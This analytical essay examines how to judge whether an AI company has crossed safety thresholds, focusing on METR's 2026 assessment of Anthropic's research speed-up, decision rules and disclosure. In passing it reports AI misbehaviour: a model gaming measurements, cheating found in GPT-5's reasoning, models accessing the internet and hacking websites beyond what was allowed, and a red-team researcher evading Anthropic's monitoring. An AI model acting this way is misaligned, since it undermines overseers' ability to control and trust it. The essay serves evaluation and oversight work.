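1. Write down the exact claim, such as "this company's models are improving at least twice as fast as they did before October 2025", and list every line of evidence about it.
2. For each line, say what one would expect to see if the claim were false. Evidence that would look much the same either way deserves little weight, however striking it is.
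3. Mark the lines that share a source, such as the same test scores or the same people.
4. Make an estimate from each line alone, preferably with a different person working on each, so that the first number doesn't anchor the rest.
5. Combine the estimates, giving lines that share a source less weight than separate ones.
6. Record who disagrees with the result, what they would conclude instead and why.

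Kwa (2026), a note that estimates research output from Anthropic's merged code, is a good example of the last step. It opens with a warning that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude had checked the maths but nobody besides Kwa had.

For a true-or-false claim, the weight of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a company's pace has doubled, or odds of 1 to 4. The company's index then starts rising faster. The evaluator thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the pace had doubled and a 20% chance if it hadn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Researchers also say in interviews that progress has sped up. Taken alone, this evidence has the same probabilities, so its likelihood ratio is also 3.

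The researchers have all seen the index, so the two lines of evidence aren't independent and the evaluator can't multiply the odds by 3 twice. Once the index is rising faster, researchers would report a speed-up in perhaps 80% of such interviews if the pace had doubled, and in 60% even if it hadn't. The interviews therefore multiply the odds by only 80 / 60, or about 1.33.

| How the evaluator treats the interviews | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the pace has doubled |
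| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the index | 9 | 69% |
| Partly dependent on it | 4 | 50% |
| No new information | 3 | 43% |

The mistake grows with each added line of evidence. If two commentators who had read about the index also said progress had sped up, and the evaluator counted all four lines as independent, the probability would reach 95%.

Nobody knows exactly how much two lines of evidence overlap, so a practical approach is to calculate the estimate at both extremes of overlap, here 43% and 69%. The overlap matters only if the two estimates lead to different decisions, in which case the evaluator should look for evidence from a different source before refining what has already been collected.

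### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public case of this kind of judgment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

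METR's own list of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power spent on training in each domain, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. Brinsa singles out another item, the date on which each model became available to most employees. An evaluator can use that date to place a model that was never publicly released on the same timeline as the others.

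Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but it could turn down individual requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic for their scores, and couldn't run its own tests to check whether Anthropic had put the same effort into eliciting capabilities from old and new models. The interviewees were also Anthropic employees, so nearly every line of evidence came from Anthropic.

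METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund it, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but it depends on companies for future access, which might make an evaluator more reluctant to publish an unwelcome finding.

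Anthropic's own interests are harder to determine. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that progress has doubled. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and a doubling would bring new obligations under its policy.

### From benchmark scores to "about twice"

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

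The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how the difficulty of tasks is spread along the scale. If the hardest tasks are further apart than assumed, the scores understate how far ahead recent models are, because those models solve the hardest tasks. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

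These variants all reuse the same scores, so they aren't separate lines of evidence, and averaging them wouldn't make the estimate more certain. They show how much the answer depends on choices the data can't settle.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and mean that 1.4 is probably more accurate. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The rivals' scores would then distort the comparison, and 1.9 would probably be more accurate. An evaluator could test the second explanation by comparing the companies' models on private tasks that none of them could have prepared for.

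The baseline also makes later progress look faster, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher than METR measured, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Some of the data points may also not be independent. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points away. dprkay infers that each pair is one model at different stages of training. If so, each pair provides little more evidence than a single model would.

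Going beyond the index, most of METR's team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The top of that range is 2.3 times the bottom, compared with 1.9 times for the confidence interval. The team's range should be wider, even though the team had seen much more evidence, because the interval describes only one source of error in one measurement, and the team also had to allow for errors in the index itself. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as its own about how to combine it.

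The central estimate of two must depend a good deal on the redacted evidence, because the public numbers alone would support a lower one. Giving equal weight to 1.9 and 1.4 yields about 1.6. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, since people tend to find what they expect in ambiguous evidence.

People who repeat the result can easily leave out that it applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model can improve twice as fast at these tasks while its ability to choose research directions improves at the old rate, or at a rate nobody has measured.

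### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR separately guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates. If AI's share were 50%, the multiplier would be 1.3. With a share of 80% and a threefold pace, it would be 2.1.

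The two numbers also cover different periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's gain must be smaller than 80%.

METR had the internal figures needed to check whether Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before, and it confidently ruled out this alternative explanation. This matters because more compute is the most obvious way for an AI company to speed up.

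Hiring is harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mention it. Anthropic was also growing during the baseline period, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company has since grown faster than before. If it now had twice as many researchers as its earlier growth would have given it, Redwood Research's formula would put the pace at ⅔ × 2^0.55 + ⅓, or about 1.3 times what it would otherwise have been. So hiring could plausibly account for all of the speed-up that METR doesn't attribute to AI, but it probably couldn't explain a doubling.

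Reinforcement learning is a more serious rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the public index until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had. Each company seems to have sped up once, at different times. If coding agents had little to do with OpenAI's acceleration, perhaps they had little to do with Anthropic's either, and Anthropic just got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later.

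This argument accepts that progress has doubled and disputes only the cause. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rebut it, because a company can move computing power into reinforcement learning without buying more. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it may well have a good rebuttal. But Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the project, says the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI were redacted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured a different explanation, a non-AI factor that Anthropic also redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

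Later data should help separate the two explanations. A delayed benefit from reasoning training should raise the rate once and then leave it roughly constant, as it did at OpenAI. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. dprkay suspects the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, which would favour AI as the cause. That reading depends on a few models with wide error bars, so I wouldn't put much weight on it yet.

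### Why the staff polls got little weight

The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted by adding emoji to a message. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, although it was by far the most dramatic number available.

In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Staff might therefore report a large speed-up whether or not progress had doubled, so such a report has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. METR had already given Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 little weight, partly for the same reason. Emoji votes are also usually visible to everyone in the channel, so later voters may have followed earlier ones.

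Even an accurate answer would need to be converted into a pace of progress. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 12-fold gain in labour makes progress about 3 times as fast. That multiple rises from 1.7 to 4.1 as the labour exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the labour it would require. Without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic's algorithms and training methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace for several months takes still more labour, and Cotra estimates roughly 10 times in total.

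Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the staff's own figure of 12. The match is some evidence that the figures are about right, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a poll result of 6 or 20 would probably have looked like a match too. The match mostly shows that the polls and METR's estimate can both be right.

These conversions let us compare three public estimates of how much AI multiplies the pace of progress. The ranges for the last two reflect only uncertainty about the exponent.

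| Evidence | AI multiplies the pace by | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's judgments of 2 and 80% | 1.7 | Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% |
| Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times the research output per person, from code merged in spring 2026 | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) | Much of the extra code may have little value |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 3.0 (1.7 to 4.1) | People overestimate how much AI helps them |

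All three estimates are above 1, which is reassuring about the direction of the effect. They aren't independent, because they all start from Anthropic's records or staff. The code estimate is also about half a year older than the polls. A simple average would be about 2.0, but only because the polls, the weakest evidence of the three, raise it. I would stay close to METR's 1.7 and treat the code estimate as a reason to think the true number might be lower.

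The polls would be more useful if they were repeated. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) used the same wording to ask about two dates. Respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Both figures may be too high, but if respondents exaggerated them by the same factor, the multiplier still grew by about half. A monthly poll at Anthropic with fixed wording and hidden votes could show whether AI's help was growing, even if nobody trusted the absolute figures.

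Interviews can also explain how AI helps, which poll averages don't. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but only if some of the extra experiments produce results.

### The redactions and what readers can check

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

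The two reasons are hard to separate, because a training method that would speed up a rival is both dangerous to publish and valuable to keep secret. The safety argument is strong for such details, but weaker for anything that would reveal how fast Anthropic is moving without revealing how. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind.

METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

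A redaction can also change the meaning of a finding. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was not yet a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company that has to redact its evidence should at least publish the full range of its estimate, which would help competitors very little.

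In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies don't make standardised claims about AI risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring much of that risk. Readers can trust the verdict of a financial audit partly because the rules are public. In METR's assessment, much of the reasoning is missing, and that is what other researchers would most need to examine. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain the full version.

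For now, readers have to treat METR's conclusion as testimony and consider whether METR would have reported "about twice" if the pace had hardly changed. That seems fairly unlikely, because METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, and had expected a smaller effect. But this is still only one line of evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, relied on the same access. Cotra's essay and the new forecasts from Lifland and colleagues both start from METR's numbers, so their agreement with METR adds almost no evidence about the size of the speed-up.

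Some checks are possible with public data. dprkay redrew METR's chart under other assumptions, using Claude to do the fitting. Assuming a one-off jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, progress after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect the research raised this to 1.69. So a jump can explain part of the gain in scores, but the slope still seems to have increased. The late-2025 change also appears in Epoch AI's public index, where nostalgebraist found it without any internal models.

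The next models' scores will be the best check on these estimates. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. Over the six months after the assessment, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 14.5 points if the estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is right, about 10.7 if 1.4 times is right, and about 7.6 if progress has returned to the old rate. The first two differ by less than 4 points, so telling them apart will probably take several models, including some that Anthropic has not released.

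## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

What a company should do depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on estimates such as METR's "about twice as fast".

### The decision rule

A company should act when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

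| Probability of a crossing | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 8.55 |

A company could truthfully write "we do not believe the model has crossed the threshold" in all four cases, because a crossing is less likely than not in each. At a probability of 1%, the company would be right to do nothing. At 45%, doing nothing would have more than 15 times the expected loss of acting. Readers can learn from the statement only that the probability is below 50%, which is the right cutoff for acting only if acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act when the threshold has been crossed.

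The line also depends on the safeguard. If the safeguard would prevent only half the harm of a miss, the line rises from 5% to 1 / (1 + 9.5), or about 9.5%. Keeping detailed logs of AI development takes little effort, so a miss might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the line would be 1%. Delaying a major release is far more disruptive, and if a miss is only four times as bad as a needless delay, the line is 20%. A company that puts the probability at 10% should then keep the logs but not delay the release. A policy that ties both measures to a single yes-or-no finding doesn't allow this, and it gives staff a reason to avoid finding that the threshold has been crossed, because that finding would also delay the release.

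### Who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. The table describes Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the frameworks the other two published in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | A risk report every three to six months, with updates for significantly more capable models | A report on the model's capabilities, from automated tests and, where needed, deeper studies | Early-warning tests, with alert levels set below the thresholds |
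| Internal reviewers | Specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it | A Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Internal safety councils |
| Final authority | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with a board committee able to review the decision | Google's corporate governance bodies |
| Outside checks | Required if a model is over the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | Third-party tests where OpenAI thinks they are warranted | Outside tests at Google's discretion, and notice to governments of serious unmitigated risks |

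The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers. Otherwise, Anthropic only tells them its decision.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting duties. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, makes determinations under it with the chief executive, and proposes changes to its wording. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Trust, but an officer who finds a threshold inconvenient is still the person best placed to get it reworded.

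Anthropic does have some internal checks on this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches to someone other than the officer. In May 2025, Anthropic also had a separate Alignment Stress Testing team critique the testing team's report on Claude Opus 4 before the decision. The current policy provides for internal feedback on weaknesses in the method but doesn't name a team to give it. Feedback is probably harder to ignore when it comes from a team whose job is to find fault.

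### Why Anthropic did not credit the Mythos Preview jump to AI

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's capabilities index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the breakpoint. Because of this acceleration, Anthropic could not rule out a crossing simply by showing that progress had not sped up, and had to consider the cause. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

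Anthropic's most direct reason was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. People usually overestimate how much AI helps them, so this is better evidence than it might seem, although researchers may also like to take credit for their own discoveries. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but published almost none, and acknowledged that it could support this reason less well in public than its others.

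Anthropic also argued that staff productivity had not risen enough to double overall progress. Staff reported roughly a fourfold gain, and Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Under Redwood Research's central formula, however, a true fourfold gain would already produce most of that increase in progress.

Another reason was that the model's early discoveries, first claimed to be major, proved smaller when investigated. But this is weak evidence about whether many small contributions had added up to a large one.

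The remaining reason was that the rise in the index up to Mythos Preview reflected the work that had gone into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. This is correct, but it is weak evidence that the threshold had not been crossed. The research threshold concerns the company's pace of progress, and if an earlier model had doubled that pace, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold without noticing. The argument mainly shows that nobody could yet measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors.

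Anthropic based the determination mainly on its daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment personally, after talking to employees and watching their work, and Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished optimising a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's interface worked, when a single test would have settled the question.

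A human researcher who did this would worry a manager. But Anthropic found the examples by searching reports of problems, and any model that thousands of people use will produce some bad failures. The results of an outside test were more favourable. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also limited the model's time, so it might have done better with more.

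Anthropic's conclusion still seems reasonable for April. The failures were evidence that AI could not fully replace its staff, and the traced human advances were evidence that AI had not caused the jump. But the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and it did not say how much less. If its confidence had fallen from 98% to 93%, the chance that it was wrong would have risen from 2% to 7%, crossing a 5% line without changing the published finding.

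### The August report and METR's review

In August, Anthropic again found that it had not crossed the research threshold, and again with less confidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low.

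METR agreed about the risk but thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had objected only to the evidence, but after reading the private version of the August report and much other internal data, it doubted the finding itself.

The private version explains some of this doubt, because it put the speed-up just below 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. The public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

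The difference matters a lot under the decision rule. METR later said it would not be surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The table shows the chance that the true figure is above 2, assuming that 1.3 to 3 is roughly a 90% range and that other central estimates are uncertain by the same ratio in each direction.

| Central estimate of the speed-up | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
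| --- | --- |
| 1.97 | 48% |
| 1.7 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 1.3 | Just under 5% |

The public report was consistent with any of these rows. Anthropic's private estimate was near the top row, and the chance of a crossing was probably well above 5%, even if the company was right that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. With these uncertainties, a company that acts at a 5% chance of a crossing could safely do nothing only if its central estimate were about 1.3 or lower.

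After reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, Cotra went further than METR and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason.

A crossing by October was less certain than Cotra's reading suggests. Anthropic's test requires progress to be twice as fast as its fastest earlier pace and twice as fast as expected without AI, but METR's central estimates imply that AI has multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow for part of the baseline period, so its fastest sustained pace may have been higher than the average METR used. Cotra was still right about the practical question, because the central estimate falls so little short that there is a substantial chance Anthropic has met the test.

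Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. In late September, Mowshowitz notes, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. On 2 November, the company added a sentence to the prospectus for its share sale saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The version filed on 26 October had contained no such claim, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news digest. In the new version, Anthropic still said that no current model had crossed the threshold, and warned that it might rewrite the policy. It also disclosed that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened. That is a strong reason to set the line low, because a company that tends to notice late should not wait until a crossing looks more likely than not.

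METR published its findings three days later. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Zinner reports that a further amendment to the prospectus on 10 November said Anthropic had met the threshold. The amendment cited future models and Anthropic's "overall rate of progress" rather than what the company had observed from current models.

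Oddly, investors learned this from a prospectus before other readers found it in a risk report. Companies can face legal claims for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, so lawyers tend to favour disclosure. A company's own safety policy creates much less pressure to disclose.

The determination may also have less effect than it seems. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The November determination named no such model, and the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest release, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Read literally, the requirement might not apply to the next report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning the review anyway.

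### Acting on a crossing that nobody can rule out

Biology gives the clearest example of a company acting before it was sure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could not rule out that further testing would show that it had. Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less, so Anthropic kept it under the lighter safeguards.

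This comes close to applying the decision rule with a low probability cutoff. Anthropic didn't publish a probability, but it treated uncertainty as a reason to act. When it reran its biology-related test prompts with the safeguards in place, they blocked every harmful response.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It found that GPT-5 had not reached High for AI self-improvement, the level at which a model's effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant.

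METR tested GPT-5 before its release, mainly for risks of losing control of the model, but the results also bear on the self-improvement finding. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours and was some way from doing the work of an experienced engineer. The remaining worry was that the tests understated its ability, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on this. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was not deliberately underperforming, but it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. METR carried out another evaluation before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, according to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

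Google DeepMind handled the same problem by setting an alert level below the threshold. In August 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert level for helping with biological and similar weapons. The company was unsure how much that knowledge would help anyone in practice, so it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, but it added safeguards as a precaution. An alert level makes such decisions easier because a company can act without first declaring that a model has a dangerous capability.

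Precaution requires a safeguard that is ready to use. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, its position was much like Anthropic's with Opus 4, but OpenAI's 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model needs.

### The closer biology calls of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its best models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It found it hard to be confident either way about Mythos Preview, but applied the safeguards anyway. The difficult question was now whether a model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview had not.

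The main evidence came from more than a dozen specialists, who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few experts could provide. Anthropic had decided to treat the novel-weapons threshold as plausibly reached if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

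On its own terms, this is fairly strong evidence. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of 12 did so would be (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. Two other tests pointed the same way, though less clearly:

- Ten biologists with PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.
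- In a test of designing biological sequences, the model's average results were in the top quarter of 57 human participants, but below the best of them.

The use of a 4 as the standard is the weaker point. The threshold then covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this wording already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because these models make such groups more productive in general. It argued that it had never intended that meaning and said it would probably revise the text. In May it narrowed the threshold to models that can substitute for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in the August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant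 groups but did not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic can reasonably defend the new wording, because a threshold that any useful research tool crosses can't be used to detect when the danger has changed, and the company announced the problem before it changed the wording. But it handled uncertainty differently than it had in 2025, when it was unsure about Opus 4 and added safeguards. In 2026, it was unsure what its threshold meant and chose the narrower reading.

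The planned response to a crossing is also fairly modest. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work and send policymakers recommendations on detecting the most worrying threats. The main drawback would be more refusals for legitimate biologists, which is real but small compared with a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, so the threshold for these measures should be low. The experts' ratings make a crossing unlikely, but whether it is unlikely enough depends on a cutoff that Anthropic has not published.

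### Whether companies should judge themselves

Companies have a conflict of interest, since they pay for the safeguards and others bear most of the harm if a crossed threshold is missed. People connected with Anthropic also have some discretion over its outside checks. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not done so.

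The argument for letting the company decide is that its staff know the system best. METR needed eleven weeks of access and help from Anthropic's researchers to interpret the data, and it published its doubts nearly four months after the date they concerned. The Responsible Scaling Officer can watch how people use a model every day, and much of what the officer learns would be hard to write down for an outsider. Companies also don't always decide in their own favour. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 although nobody outside the company compelled it to, and it declared the research threshold met while preparing to sell shares.

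But insiders also miss things. Mowshowitz notes that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three of these incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only in a large review it started after an incident at OpenAI. METR found another weakness by placing a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. METR added that monitoring the researcher's notes as well would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so a current model would find evading the monitoring much harder.

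A company's staff know their system well, which is a good reason to let them estimate the probability that it has crossed a threshold. But this knowledge gives them no special insight into how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, and their interests differ most from the public's on that question. A government or an independent body could therefore set a probability cutoff for each safeguard. The company and an outside reviewer with access to the same evidence would each publish an estimate, and a safeguard would start if either estimate were above its cutoff.

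Companies could object that this lets one overcautious reviewer impose large costs. That would be a fair objection to an expensive measure such as a long pause, but the line for such a measure would also be higher. Anthropic accepts the general principle, and its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

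## Stating the judgment and its uncertainty

A government can compare a company's estimate with a cutoff only if the company publishes a number. Most published findings use words such as "low" or "unlikely" instead, and readers disagree widely about what these words mean.

### How readers interpret probability words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

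Later experiments found the same problem among ordinary readers. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers took the probability words to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated the chance of events the panel called very unlikely.

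Publishing a list of definitions does little to help readers interpret probability terms as intended. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested several formats on 924 people. Without definitions, readers' interpretations matched the official US intelligence meanings 32% of the time. Putting the numerical meaning in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, but linking to a table of definitions made no substantial difference.

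"Low risk" is even harder to interpret than "unlikely", because it can refer to a small probability, a small amount of harm or a small increase over the risk from other companies' models. METR and Anthropic both rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low, so someone who saw only these ratings would not know that they disagreed about the research threshold.

### Two official scales

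British defence analysts developed a shared scale for expressing probability in the early 2000s, and analysts across UK intelligence now use an updated version. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out this "probability yardstick", which has seven terms with separate ranges. The ranges on the climate panel's scale overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

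| Term | UK yardstick | Climate panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain (UK), virtually certain (panel) | 95% to just under 100% | 99–100% |
| Highly likely (UK), very likely (panel) | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility (UK only) | 40% to just under 50% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely (UK), very unlikely (panel) | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Remote chance (UK), exceptionally unlikely (panel) | Above 0% to 5% | 0–1% |

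An AI company that writes "unlikely" should therefore name its scale, or preferably put the range in brackets each time.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the yardstick to AI in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judging that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, which is high enough to justify acting under any of the cutoffs discussed earlier, though many readers would take the word as reassurance. The wording doesn't specify whether the period ends at the start or the end of 2027, or what counts as "advanced". By December 2026, the NCSC had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so people may soon be arguing about both points.

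The yardstick is too coarse for very rare catastrophes. The two forecasts of a human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, both fall under "remote chance", although the second is five times the first.

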